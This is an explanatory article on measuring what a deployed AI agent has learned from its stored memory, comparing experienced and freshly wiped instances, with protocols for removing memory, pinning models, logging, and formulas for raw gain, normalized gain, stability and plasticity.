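# Fresh instances against accumulated memory: measuring what a deployed AI agent has learned

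## What is compared, and why wipe an agent's memory?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a database query, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result, returned as text, to choose its next action. The trained language model inside the agent is the *base model*. Everything it learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these typically stay fixed after release. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the control loop, and the code that reads and writes whatever the agent keeps from one task to the next.

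Such an agent can get better at its work without any change to its model. As Wang (2026) describes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, it may get better at searching, at picking tools, or at confirming that it has completed a job. Evaluators measure this improvement with an *ablation*, in which they remove one part of a system, here the agent's stored experience, and rerun the same test to see what that part contributed.

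### How a frozen model improves

A base model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one session to the next. It works from its context window, the limited text it can read at one time, which resets between sessions. Anything the model worked out about a customer on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless the scaffold saved it. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines agent memory as storage that holds facts, preferences and past actions across separate sessions.

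Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the steps for one such system in its developer documentation, *Memory tool*. The scaffold gives the model a directory of files and a standing instruction to check it before doing anything else. When a task arrives, the model requests a listing of the directory, and the developer's application runs the request and returns the file names. The model then asks for a file that looks relevant, and its text enters the context window. While it works, the model can create, edit or delete files in the same way. In the worked example, the task is a customer-service ticket, and the directory holds one file of service guidelines and another of refund policies. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the files affect its actions only through the text in its context window.

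机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's memory research, reports that the company defines memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions. The definition excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning (what a model picks up within a single conversation), and compaction, where the model summarises the older part of a long conversation to make room for more.

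### Two weeks with a support agent

In a hypothetical case, a company deploys a support agent to answer billing questions and gives it access to a customer database that has grown for fifteen years without documentation. The first ticket concerns a missing refund. The agent looks in a table named "payments", finds nothing, tries several others, and discovers on its ninth query that refunds are in a table named "adj2", with amounts in cents where the rest of the database uses dollars. It answers the customer. Before the session ends, it writes two lines to a file, one on where refunds are stored and one on the unit.

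On Wednesday another customer asks about a refund. The agent reads the file first and needs two queries. By the second Monday it has looked up so many refunds that it saves a short program that takes a customer number and returns the refund history in dollars. That Thursday a human colleague points out that status code 7 marks an account the company has merged with another. The agent had been telling these customers that their accounts were closed, and it adds the correction to the file. By the second Friday it handles in a minute the sort of ticket that took most of the first morning, though its base model's weights are unchanged since the company installed it.

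The file of notes is the agent's *memory store*, the text it saves from its own experience and can read in later tasks. The refund program belongs to its *skill library*, the programs or written procedures it has saved for reuse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to classify and test agent memory, divides the contents more finely into episodic, semantic and procedural. A log of the first refund ticket would be episodic, the layout of the tables semantic, and the refund program procedural. The best-known procedural store is the library of programs that Voyager, a Minecraft agent, writes for itself. People write skills too, and Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, describes skills as documents in which experts set down procedural knowledge. A procedure that a human expert supplied with the product does not come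 from the agent's experience, so the comparison treats it as part of the scaffold.

The invented agent resembles one at OpenAI that answers employees' questions about company data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes some 70,000 datasets, many of them hard to tell apart. When a user corrects the agent, or the agent finds out something non-obvious, it offers to save the lesson. In one case it could not filter for a particular experiment until it had the exact string to match in memory. Xu and her colleagues also show the agent given the same question about daily users with and without its memory. Without memory it had been working for 22 minutes and 41 seconds; with memory it took 1 minute 22. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers a single question, chosen by the people who built the system, and it measures speed, not correctness.

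Memory of this kind is now an ordinary product feature. In January 2026 GitHub (2026) released a memory feature for Copilot, its coding assistant, to all paying users as a public preview. Copilot saves small insights about a code repository as it works, checks them against the current code before using them, and drops them after 28 days. The agent that reviews code can also use what the coding agent learns, so an agent's stored experience may come from another agent. Anthropic sells a similar feature, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, to companies that build on its models. On 3 December Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, reported that Salesforce, a large vendor of business software, had also added memory to its agents.

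### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the company tested its support agent on the Friday before launch. The result describes an agent without the refund note, the refund program or the correction about merged accounts. After two weeks, the agent in use has a different memory. Its memory can also change without a person editing it or a customer talking to it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memories. The developer can review the changes first or let the process write them directly, in which case the agent may change overnight without a new release.

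An agent with accumulated memory may also be worse than a fresh instance. Xu and her colleagues warn that with an evolving agent "quality can drift just as easily as it can improve", and they continuously run a fixed set of questions with known answers to catch it. Chen measured a rather extreme version of this drift. Models rewrote expert skills over many rounds without testing them on a task or getting feedback, and agents then worked with the rewritten skills. Every model did worse on every benchmark, by 15 points on average on SkillsBench after thirty rounds. Deployed agents usually get some feedback, so this figure doesn't predict how they will do, but it shows that an agent that keeps revising its stored knowledge is not necessarily improving.

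Testing the agent again today would correctly describe its present ability but would not show where that ability came from. Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. If the support agent now closes nine tickets in ten, its notes may be the reason, or the tickets may be so easy that the base model could have closed nine in ten on the first day.

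*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to get around this problem. It tests whether AI systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. The researchers point out that a generally strong system can score high without learning anything, while a weaker one that does use its experience may score lower. One of the benchmark's tasks closely resembles the support agent's situation. An agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose layout the researchers deliberately obscured: tables have names like "g2_reviews", a column named "vrf" records verified status, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars elsewhere. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Because the layout is peculiar to this database, a model cannot have learned it in training. Halfway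 through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of the agent's stored knowledge false. In most real workplaces, however, the model's general knowledge and the agent's acquired knowledge overlap, and a score alone cannot separate them.

An evaluator also can't tell how much an agent has learned from how much it has stored. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports on Anthropic's trials with Pokémon Red, in which an older model, Sonnet 3.7, produced 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. A newer model, Fable 5, kept nine files and won four badges. The two runs used different base models, so they are weak evidence of how the notes affected either model's play, but a large number of files is clearly not evidence that the files are useful.

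### Two instances and a subtraction

The evaluator needs to compare two instances of an agent that differ only in their stored experience. The *experienced instance* has everything the agent has stored since deployment. The *fresh instance* has the same base model and scaffold but none of that stored experience. Both attempt the same tasks under the same scoring, and the *gain* is the experienced instance's score minus the fresh instance's score.

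Suppose the experienced support agent resolves 90 of 100 test tickets. How much its memory contributed depends on the fresh instance's score. If the fresh instance resolves 55, what the agent stored accounts for the difference of 35 tickets. If it resolves 88, the model could nearly always do this work without the notes, and two weeks of notes have added almost nothing the test can detect. If it resolves 94, the notes are making the agent worse.

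Researchers use different names for the two conditions. Asawa and colleagues compare a "stateful" run with a "stateless" one, while *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses "stateful" and "reset". Lorica recommends that companies make the same comparison, using an identical version of the agent whose memory the operator wipes between tasks. Wiping between tasks matters because a fresh instance that is allowed to take notes during the test will start learning again.

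The score from release is an easy baseline to use but an unreliable one. Two weeks or six months later, the tickets are different, the developers have probably adjusted the prompts, and the vendor may have replaced the base model. Any of these can change the score. Many published success stories are open to the same doubt. Anthropic's announcement of its memory product includes a statement that agents at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory, but Anthropic does not describe the comparison behind the figure. If Rakuten ran the agents side by side with and without memory, the figure is a gain in the sense used here. If it compared one quarter with an earlier one, the figure also includes the effects of anything else that changed in between.

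### What "learned" means

Learning needs a definition that does not depend on weights. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) begin *ExpeL*, a paper on an agent that extracts written insights from its own past attempts, with a definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. On this definition, a program has learned from its experience, E, if that experience makes it do better on some class of tasks, T, according to a chosen measure of performance, P.

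The definition doesn't specify how a program learns, so one that improves because it reads a text file counts as learning, just as one whose weights have changed does. This is why Zhao and colleagues can describe an agent as learning even though they never modify its model. The definition also fits the two-instance comparison almost term by term. E is what the agent has stored since deployment, T is the set of test tasks, and P is the score. The fresh instance provides the performance without E, which is the baseline for measuring improvement.

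Learning in Mitchell's sense is relative to both the tasks T and the performance measure P. The support agent may have learned a great deal about refunds and nothing about password resets, in which case a test made up of password tickets would show no gain. If the fresh instance also resolves every refund ticket in the end, a score that counts resolved tickets will show no difference, but a score that counts queries will show nine queries against two.

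### Wiping and withholding

Evaluators can remove an agent's experience in two ways. *Wiping* means copying the agent and deleting the memory store in the copy. *Withholding* means leaving the store in place and blocking the agent's access to it during the test. Done thoroughly, both should produce the same fresh instance, but they fail in different ways.

Wiping fails when experience survives outside the part that the evaluator deleted. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that deleting a record does not necessarily remove its influence from summaries or procedures that the agent derived from it. If the company deletes the support agent's notes but not the refund program, the "adj2" table and the conversion from cents remain in the program's code.

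Withholding fails if the agent can reach its memory another way. In Claude Managed Agents, the memories are files on an ordinary filesystem, which the agent reads with its usual command-line tools, so switching off a dedicated memory command would not be enough. A block can also disturb the agent. A model told to consult its memory first may spend several steps trying to get past an error message, whereas it would just start work if it found an empty directory. The test would then measure the effect of the block along with the loss of the notes. But withholding is easy to undo, and the evaluator can apply it selectively, for instance by blocking the notes while leaving the skill library open. Lowering a record's priority in the scaffold's search, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls soft suppression, is neither wiping nor withholding, since the record can still turn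 up.

Commercial platforms have controls that resemble both operations, but an evaluator should use them carefully. On Claude Managed Agents, according to i-SCOOP, archiving a memory store makes it read-only and keeps it out of new sessions, while deleting it removes the store with all its memories and their earlier versions. Unlike withholding, archiving can't be reversed on the platform, so archiving the live store for a short test would shut every later session of the working agent out of it. Since developers can export the memories as files, it is safer to leave the original store alone and set up the fresh instance as a separate copy of the agent with an empty store.

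## What has to be removed, and what has to stay the same?

Removing only a deployed agent's stored experience is hard, because that experience is usually spread across several places and the agent keeps changing during the evaluation.

### The protocol

1. Freeze the agent and copy it. The copy holds the notes, skills, prompts, settings and logs as they stood at one moment. The evaluator switches off scheduled jobs such as dreaming in the copy, since they could rewrite its memory between the first test task and the last.
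2. Pin the model version, so that both instances call exactly the same base model with the same settings.
3. List every place where the agent's experience can sit.
4. Build the fresh instance from the copy. It keeps today's scaffold, including any changes the developers have made since release, and loses only what is on the list.
5. Run both instances on identical tasks, from the same starting environment and under the same limits and scoring.
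6. Log everything that each instance reads.

Pinning covers more than the model's name. *AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the memory of agents that operate simulated spacecraft, used the same language model and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) for every memory system it compared. It also fixed the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search can find passages with similar meaning. If a vendor changes that model, the same database may return different notes for the same question.

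The evaluator needs the log because stored experience may never reach the model. Lorica describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memory entries before it saw each task. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 returns where it was available. An evaluator who found no gain and had no log might conclude that the rules were useless, though the agent had mostly worked without them. Models also differ in how often they read their memory before answering. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. Adding one line to the prompt, telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its files first and then verify its hypotheses, nearly doubled its score.

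For the fresh agent, the log is a way to detect leaks. If the fresh support agent sends its first refund query straight to the table "adj2", it found the name somewhere, and the log should show where. The log has to include the full text of each prompt, because a list of the files the agent opened can miss text that the model read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file named MEMORY.md into every session, as Rijo notes, so the model reads that text without requesting it.

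### Places where experience can sit

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises builders to declare whatever state remains after the process that did the work has ended. The evaluator also needs a list of this state. For the support agent, the list includes the notes, the refund program and other, less obvious entries.

Memory files are easy to find, but they may be in several directories. Claude Code loads instruction files from user, project and organisation locations, and keeps a separate directory of automatic notes for each project. People usually write the instruction files, so those files are part of the scaffold unless the agent has edited them. Several agents can also share a store, as Anthropic's managed platform allows, so a fresh support agent with an empty store of its own could still read what another agent had written about "adj2" in a company-wide store.

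A vector database stores memories with their embeddings, and the scaffold copies the closest matches into the context window when a task begins. The evaluator empties the database but keeps the search function, which is part of the scaffold. Commercial services often store the same experience twice. According to Rijo, Amazon's AgentCore Memory keeps raw conversation events for 30 days by default and builds longer-lasting memories from them, such as facts, preferences and summaries. To remove the experience, the evaluator has to delete both the events and the memories built from them.

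With a skill library, the evaluator has to remove the skills the agent wrote, such as the refund program, and keep the procedures that came with the product. If the agent has rewritten an expert's document, as models did in Chen's experiment, the evaluator should restore the expert's original text. Deleting the skill would take away something the company supplied, and leaving it as is would give the fresh instance the agent's revisions.

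Prompts need the same treatment if the agent can edit them. ACE, one of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested, updates a playbook after every problem. After several months, such a prompt may mix sentences from the developers and the agent, and only a version history that records who made each change can separate them.

Conversation history often survives the deletion of a memory store. In Claude Managed Agents, the session log is a second durable record, which i-SCOOP describes as stored outside the harness. ChatGPT likewise separates the memories a user asked it to save from what it gathers from past chats. An agent that can search its log may do as well as one with a memory system. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports that agents that just query their own event logs get the best results on all the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing for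 strong models. The ranking calls for some caution because Kumar published it on the blog of a software vendor, Hatchery, but even a much weaker result would make a readable log a serious leak.

Logs can also refill a store that the evaluator has emptied. Jarmak describes a design in which one program appends everything to a permanent record and a second, the distiller, writes the agent's memories from that record, so engineers can rebuild the memories at any time. Dreaming works similarly. In one of Anthropic's Pokémon trials, Claude had noted the wrong location for a building, and a dreaming pass corrected the note by comparing it with the session record. If the support agent's logs remain and the nightly job still runs, the fresh instance may have its notes about refunds back by morning.

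*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists a less visible place where memory can be stored: the numerical state that a model builds up while it processes text. A system can save this state and reload it later, even from disk. People can't read or edit the saved file as they would a note, so the evaluator has to delete all of it.

### Traces in the environment

Some experience is stored outside the agent. The support agent might have created a view in the company's database, a saved query that looks like a table, and named it "refunds_in_dollars". If the evaluator deletes the notes and the refund program but leaves the view, the fresh instance will find it the first time it lists the tables. Similarly, a coding agent leaves comments, tests and helper scripts in the repository, and a game agent leaves items in its inventory. Voyager's developers therefore cleared the inventory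 and started a new world before testing transfer.

The evaluator can handle the view in three ways. Deleting it for both instances may lead the experienced instance to waste queries on it, because its notes still describe it. Keeping it for both lets the fresh instance benefit from the agent's past work, so the measured gain is too small. Treating it as part of the skill library, so that only the experienced instance has it, fits the purpose of the comparison best. But the evaluator must then distinguish the agent's changes from everyone else's, which may be impossible in a database that many people edit.

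Accounts need more care. Over two weeks, the support agent may have gained permission to read an archive of old invoices. A fresh instance running under a new account would fail on some tickets because it can't open the archive, regardless of what it knows, so both instances should have the same permissions. The saved searches, sent messages and comments on old tickets that the account has accumulated are traces, like the view.

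Each run also needs its own clean copy of the environment, or the second instance will find whatever the first left behind. Wu and colleagues set up a separate workspace and memory store for every test, and cleared workspaces, skills and storage before the next test.

### When the experience is in the weights

So far the model's weights have been fixed, but some systems keep training after release. Suppose the company fine-tunes the support agent's model every month, continuing its training on the tickets the agent has resolved. After three months, the location of the refunds may be in the weights as well as in the notes. If so, an evaluator who deletes every file and database would get an instance that has no notes but still goes to "adj2" first.

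What the agent learned from the refund tickets is harder to delete from its weights than from a written note, because a training step changes a great many weights slightly, and each weight affects the model's behaviour on many other subjects. No part of the model corresponds to the refund tickets. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes experience in the weights as hard to localise and much harder to delete record by record than experience in an external store. Editing the model until it no longer produces a learned fact is a poor substitute for deletion, because even successful edits to single facts can damage unrelated abilities.

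The evaluator has to go back to earlier weights instead. If the company trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside a frozen base model, detaching the adapter restores the original. If the company changed the base model or merged the adapter into it, the evaluator needs a copy saved before the first update. If the monthly training also included new product manuals, the difference between the old and new weights reflects the manuals as well as the agent's experience. The proper control is a model that went through the same training on everything except the agent's own tickets. Training one is expensive, and a company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't do it.

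If the old weights are still available, a useful test is to run four instances, one for each combination of old or new weights with old or new notes. If the notes improve performance only with the old weights, the new weights probably learned what the notes contain during training.

### Choices that change the score

A complete inventory still leaves several decisions, and each can change the size of the gain.

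The fresh instance can start with an empty store or with the store as it stood on the first day. These are the same if the agent shipped without any notes, but they differ if, for example, the company gave the support agent a file of refund policies. Suppose the experienced agent resolves 90 of 100 tickets, a fresh instance with the policies resolves 55, and one with an empty store resolves 40. The gain is then 35 tickets or 50, and the extra 15 come from a document that a person wrote. The day-one store is right for measuring what the agent has learned since deployment. The empty store measures what all the stored text contributes, which is useful for deciding whether to maintain it. *agent-memory-bench*, a benchmark for the memory of coding agents, includes a bare instance with only the repository and the prompt, and no instruction file. This shows which tasks the agent could have solved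 anyway, and the benchmark counts a memory system as harmful where it fails a task that the bare agent solved.

Next, the evaluator can remove the memory tool or leave it in place with an empty store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains why these differ. When a developer attaches a store, the platform also adds a note on where to look to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every task). An agent with an empty store has that note and may use a step or two checking the directory, while an agent without a store has no note and no directory to check. Since the tool is part of the scaffold, the fresh instance should keep it. Removing the tool tests the whole memory feature, including the effects of the note and the extra steps.

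An evaluator who removes the memory tool must keep everything else the same. Rijo cites an internal search test in which Anthropic's agent did 39% better than a baseline when it had both the memory tool and a feature that automatically clears old tool results. With the clearing feature alone it did 29% better, so the memory tool added only 10 percentage points. An evaluator who compared the full system with the baseline and attributed the whole gain to memory would have overstated its contribution almost fourfold.

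Both instances also need the same budget of steps and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Memory uses some of this budget. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, adding a memory system raised total token use by between 13.1% and 46.3% within a single session. For a deployed agent, a cap that includes the tokens spent on its own notes is fairer, because the operator pays for those tokens too. The size of the context window can also affect the score. The same agent scored 3.54 points higher out of 100 with a window of 128,000 tokens, which forced it to summarise older material, than with one of 262,000 tokens, which held the complete history. An evaluator who gave the experienced instance a larger window to make room for its notes would therefore be changing both its memory and its window size.

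Unequal limits can produce large differences. Wu and colleagues ran SpaceMind, a specialised spacecraft agent, with its own settings, and it scored 44.10 against 78.20 for the general-purpose agent. SpaceMind could generate at most 1,024 tokens per call, while the other agent could generate 16,384. The researchers think such limits help explain the low score, which they present only as a reference for the whole system. To test whether the content of the notes matters, and not just their length, *agent-memory-bench* also has an arm with filler text of the same length.

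### Writing during the test

The experienced instance should be able to read its memory during the test but not add to it. If it stores what it learns on the third ticket, it may do better on the thirtieth for that reason alone. The fresh instance might rediscover "adj2" halfway through a long test and write it down, which would shrink the measured gain as the test goes on.

The damage lasts beyond the test if the notes remain. In Anthropic's trials on Continual Learning Bench, the agent received the correct answer after each question and could then write a memory. This is a sensible way to study learning, but an evaluator who asked a deployed agent the same questions a month later would be testing whether it had kept the answers. Real tickets bring the same risk, since the agent may have handled them already. For any capability claim, Jarmak requires that the solution not depend on earlier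 exposure to the task or on exposure during it. The safest test items for the support agent are tickets that arrived after the evaluator froze the copy.

One way to prevent this is to make the store read-only, an option on Claude Managed Agents. But a read-only store can produce the same distracting errors as a blocked one, and it stops an agent from writing plans in its memory directory during a long task. Letting both instances write to a temporary copy, and restoring the original before each new task, avoids both problems. The evaluator must also keep the test logs away from the live agent and from any process that builds memories out of logs. The temporary or incognito modes of consumer assistants are unsuitable for the experienced instance because they block reading as well as writing.

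Asawa and colleagues deliberately let the system write to memory during the test. Their experienced run starts with no saved state and accumulates it, while the comparison run handles each problem separately. Their result measures a system's ability to learn during the test, while a test with memory writing turned off measures what a deployed agent had already learned.

### Does the current conversation count as memory?

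Researchers disagree about what counts as memory, and this changes what the evaluator has to remove. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) excludes the current conversation and any summary of it from its definition. In Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, a stateless system acts only on the current problem, while a stateful one acts on the full history of earlier problems and scores, whether that history is in a memory system or just the growing conversation. One of their systems only keeps the whole conversation. With Sonnet 4.6 as its model, it showed a larger gain than any other system they tested, although under Anthropic's definition it has no memory to remove.

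The choice of definition affects what information the support agent's fresh instance has. Suppose the agent works through a week's tickets in one long conversation, and compaction has reduced Monday's work to a summary that mentions "adj2". Under Anthropic's definition, an evaluator deletes the notes but leaves the summary, so the fresh instance can still use it to find the refunds. Under Asawa and colleagues' definition, the evaluator starts a new conversation for every ticket, so the fresh instance has to search for the table again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also counts the weights, so its fresh instance would need the old model too.

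Anthropic's definition suits a developer who wants to know whether a memory directory adds anything to an agent that already has its conversation. The wider definition is better for measuring what a deployed agent has learned, because the table name affects the next query in the same way whether it comes from a file or a summary. Many agents avoid the problem by starting a new session for each task, which leaves no earlier conversation to classify. Anthropic's trials on Continual Learning Bench did this for every question and carried over only the memory directory.

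Each of AstroMemBench's 2,240 tests gives an agent 30 turns of past operations and then a task that depends on them. In one pair of tests, the agent has to put away a supply line. The request and the menu of actions are identical, but an earlier turn in one history records that the line was successfully connected to a port, and the same turn in the other records only a plan to connect it. The agent must disconnect the line in the first case and can stow it directly in the second.

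Wu and colleagues ran these tests in two ways. In the same-session arm, the agent does the task in the conversation where it received the history. In the new-session arm, it starts a new conversation and has only what its memory system saved. They tested Pi, an open-source agent framework, on its own and with two memory systems. One is RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which here stores pieces of the history and retrieves the relevant ones. The other, Mem0, extracts important information from the history and keeps it up to date. These are the mean scores out of 100, with the shorter version of the histories and a window large enough to hold them:

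| Agent | Same session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Pi alone | 83.12 | 21.10 |
| Pi with RAG | 88.63 | 59.43 |
| Pi with Mem0 | 87.56 | 75.71 |

If the conversation doesn't count as memory, the evaluator can leave it in both instances and compare them within the same session. Mem0 then adds only 4.43 points, because Pi alone can still see the full history. If the conversation does count, the fresh instance is Pi alone in a new session, and Pi with Mem0, also in a new session, scores 54.61 points higher. Compared with the same fresh instance, Pi's own conversation adds 62.02 points without any memory system. The tasks, model and memory system are the same in all of these comparisons.

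The researchers wrote the agent's history themselves and built every test to require it, so a gap of this size is weak evidence of how much an agent would gain from notes it collected itself at work. The choice of arm can also change which memory system looks better. In the same session, Mem0 scored 1.07 points below RAG, a difference small enough to be chance, but after a restart it scored 16.28 points above.

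## How is the gain calculated?

Once both instances have attempted the same tasks, the evaluator has two scores for each task and subtracts one from the other. In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues call a score a reward, *r*, and mark it *sf* for the stateful (experienced) run and *sl* for the stateless (fresh) run. For task number *t* in a sequence of *n* tasks, the gain is

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ(sf) − *r*ₜ(sl)

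and the gain for the whole sequence is the sum of these differences:

*g* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ

Suppose the evaluator scores the support agent's tickets the way the benchmark scores database questions. The score is the share of the 15 allowed queries left unused, or 0 for a wrong answer. A fresh instance that needs nine queries for a refund ticket scores 1 − 9/15 = 0.40. The experienced instance needs two and scores 1 − 2/15 = 0.87, so the gain on this ticket is 0.47. If a password ticket takes each instance one query, the gain on that ticket is 0 and the total for the two tickets is still 0.47.

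Sums from different sequences are not comparable. The database sequence has 40 questions worth at most 1 each, while a poker sequence has 120 hands and measures profit in multiples of a compulsory bet. Asawa and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalized gain:

*ĝ* = (*r̄*(sf) − *r̄*(sl)) ÷ (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r̄*(sl))

Here *r̄* is the mean reward per task and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible mean reward. The denominator is the headroom, the distance between the fresh instance's score and *r*ₘₐₓ. A normalized gain of 0.24 means the agent's experience closed 24% of that distance. Richard Hake used a similar measure in his 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students.

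The same formulas work for a deployed agent with a frozen memory, except that the agent has its stored experience from the first test task onwards.

### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose the support agent scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on four successive tickets, and a fresh instance, wiped before each ticket, gets the same scores. The gain is zero on every ticket, and the scores rose because the tickets got easier. Now suppose the agent scores 0.6 on all four tickets, while the fresh instance scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The agent's scores are flat, but its gain rises from 0 to 0.3 because its notes made up for the increasing difficulty. Rising scores are a reliable sign of learning only when the tasks are about equally hard. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) orders the 100 tasks in each of five subject areas roughly from easy to hard, so an agent could learn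 throughout and still score lower at the end than at the start.

Both instances face the same task, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels the effect of the task's difficulty. A long, ambiguous ticket lowers both scores, and a trivial one raises both. Some effect remains because difficulty also affects how much the notes can help. If both instances score 1.0 on an easy ticket, or 0 on an impossible one, the gain is zero whatever the notes contain. The gain therefore depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it.

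A gain can even come mostly from the fresh instance's failures. In the database sequence, the best-ranked system often scored zero on a question without memory but maintained a minimum level of performance with it, so the score with memory did not have to rise for a gap to appear.

### A worked example

The two agents in this table are invented. Each attempts the same 100 tickets with and without its memory, and the score is the share it resolves, so the maximum is 1.0.

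| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with memory | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Score without memory | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Gain | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Headroom | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Normalized gain | 0.24 | about 0.17 |

The scores with memory show which agent does the job better today. Agent B resolves 28 more tickets, so a company choosing between the two would pick B. But these scores don't show that B could do nearly all of this work on its first day.

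The raw gain is the number of extra tickets an agent resolves with its memory, which is 12 for Agent A and 2 for Agent B. A's raw gain is six times B's, but A had 50 unresolved tickets left to gain and B had only 12. The normalized gain divides the raw gain by that number, giving 0.24 for A and 0.17 for B. It doesn't measure how good either agent is overall. An agent that went from resolving no tickets to resolving 24% of them would have the same normalized gain as A while still failing about three quarters of its tickets.

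Normalized gain also depends on the ceiling, which is often an estimate. For the poker sequence, Asawa and colleagues simulated an expert who knows the opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards, and used that expert's profit as the maximum. In the support example, suppose nobody could resolve five of the hundred tickets because the customers never replied. The ceiling is then 0.95, so Agent A's normalized gain is 0.12/0.45, or 0.27, and Agent B's is 0.02/0.07, or 0.29. The lower ceiling puts B ahead, although neither agent's results have changed.

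Equal losses can also produce very different normalized gains. If bad notes lowered each agent's score by 12 tickets, the normalized gain would be −0.24 for A and −1.00 for B. An average of normalized gains across several sequences can therefore depend heavily on a single sequence in which the fresh instance already scored close to the maximum.

For these reasons, an evaluator should report the absolute score beside the gain. Asawa and colleagues do this with a normalized reward, which replaces the system's own fresh score with a fixed outside reference, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory:

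*r̂* = (*r̄*(sf) − *r*ᵣₑ𝒻) ÷ (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ᵣₑ𝒻)

If the reference system resolved 55 of the invented tickets, Agent A's normalized reward would be 0.16 and Agent B's 0.78. The two measures can differ as much in practice. One notepad system had a normalized gain of 18.2% but a normalized reward of only 3.5%. In *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a talk on the benchmark, Asawa recommends looking at reward, gain and cost side by side rather than combining them into one figure.

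### Stability and plasticity

Suppose the company migrates its billing database and renames "adj2". The support agent may still benefit from what it knew before, such as how refunds work, and may also learn the new layout quickly. The total gain combines both effects, so Asawa and colleagues divide it by each task's place in the sequence. They call a run of tasks under the same conditions a variant. *Stability* is the part of the gain from the first task of each variant, when the agent has had no feedback under the new conditions and can rely only on older knowledge. *Plasticity* is the part from the remaining tasks, which follow at least one round of feedback under those conditions.

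stability = share of first tasks × mean gain on first tasks ÷ headroom

plasticity = share of other tasks × mean gain on other tasks ÷ headroom

The headroom is the average over the whole sequence in both formulas, so the two parts add up to the normalized gain.

As an example with invented scores, suppose the fresh instance averages 0.40 on every question in the database sequence, which has a migration after question 20. The run with memory scores 0.40 on question 1 (when its memory is still empty), 0.60 on question 21 (just after the migration) and 0.70 on the other 38. Questions 1 and 21 are 5% of the sequence and have a mean gain of 0.10, so stability is 0.05 × 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.008. The other 95% have a mean gain of 0.30, so plasticity is 0.95 × 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.475.

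Stability looks negligible here, although the agent beat the fresh instance by 0.20 straight after the migration. The figure is small because only two questions contribute to it, and the agent answered one of them before it had any experience. Whether stability is positive or negative is more informative than its size. If outdated notes had lowered the score on question 21 to 0.10, stability would be about −0.013, indicating that the agent misapplied old knowledge, even if it recovered on the next question. Plasticity includes some reuse of old knowledge, since an agent answering question 22 can still use whatever survived the migration. The split between stability and plasticity is most useful for comparing systems on the same sequence.

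*Stability* and *plasticity* have other definitions. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, defines plasticity as the average success rate on each task right after the agent has processed it, and stability as how well the agent keeps its performance on earlier tasks. It combines the two in a harmonic mean. The plasticity score does not compare the agent with a fresh instance, so a strong base model can score high without learning anything.

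A more direct way to measure retention in a deployed agent is to test the same ability twice. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes measuring the gain right after the agent has learned something and again after a delay, then dividing the later gain by the earlier one. If the support agent's notes produced a gain of 0.30 on refund tickets in the first week and 0.15 a month later, the agent has retained half of it. The ratio makes sense only if the first gain was positive, because otherwise there was no gain to retain. The evaluator should also record how much the agent stored between the two tests, and how similar or contradictory it was, because a month with many new notes can reduce the gain more than a month with few.

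### Gains in time, cost and human help

A score that counts only resolved tickets doesn't measure the queries that the support agent's notes save, so some scores combine success with speed. In the coding sequence of Continual Learning Bench, an agent fixes real software bugs with a limit of 40 steps each. A fix earns 1 − (steps − 1)/40, and a failure earns 0. If an agent fixes a bug in 21 steps without memory and 11 with it, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. But an average of 0.50 can come from an agent that fixes every bug in 21 steps or one that fixes half of them in a single step, so evaluators should also report success and steps separately.

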